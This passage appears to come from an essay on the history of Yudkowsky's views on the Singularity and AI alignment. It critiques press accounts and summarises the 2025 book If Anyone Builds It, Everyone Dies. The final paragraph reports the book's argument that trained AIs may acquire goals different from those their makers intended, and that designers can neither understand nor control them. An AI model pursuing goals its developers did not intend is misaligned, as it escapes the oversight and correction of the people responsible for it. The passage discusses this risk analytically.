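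Becker also changed his mind. He told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that he first thought of rationalists, effective altruists and believers in the Singularity as "mostly harmless", until he saw that people were taking them seriously. The article defines the Singularity as the point when technology blends human and machine. This is close to Kurzweil's picture, but in *The Plan to Singularity* the word meant the creation of a mind more intelligent than any human, whatever happened to people. If we merge with the machines, there may be no separate mind whose goals could conflict with ours, so a reader who knows only the Gazette's definition cannot see what Yudkowsky changed his mind about. The journalist John Horgan had made a similar mistake. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he recalls interviewing Yudkowsky in 2008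 on the assumption that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil, and says that it "didn't go well".

The blog dw2blog (2025) agrees with Becker that some of the people he criticizes have a self-righteous moral certainty and ignore their critics. But it objects that he attacks weak versions of the concern about AI that its designers can neither understand nor control. Even if Becker is right about where Yudkowsky's beliefs came from, he still has to show that they are false. Wiener's argument about a war machine does not depend on beliefs about immortality, nanotechnology or the colonization of space.

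Friendlier accounts can also mislead. Timelines Wiki fairly summarizes the change of mind in one sentence, but it also lists *Coding a Transhuman AI* and *The Plan to Singularity* among the writings that laid "the groundwork for the AI alignment problem". Both belong to the history of the problem mainly as examples of it. In the first version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky told programmers to keep their own values out of the AI, and in *The Plan to Singularity* he told his readers not to be picky.

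In September 2025 Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, the president of his institute. They argue that companies grow their AIs through training instead of designing them, so an AI may end up with different goals from the ones its makers trained it to have. Natural selection, for example, favoured human ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners without calories. This argument does not rest on Yudkowsky's biography. He had argued in 1998 that programmers should not choose an AI's goals, and now argues that they are unable to do so with present methods.
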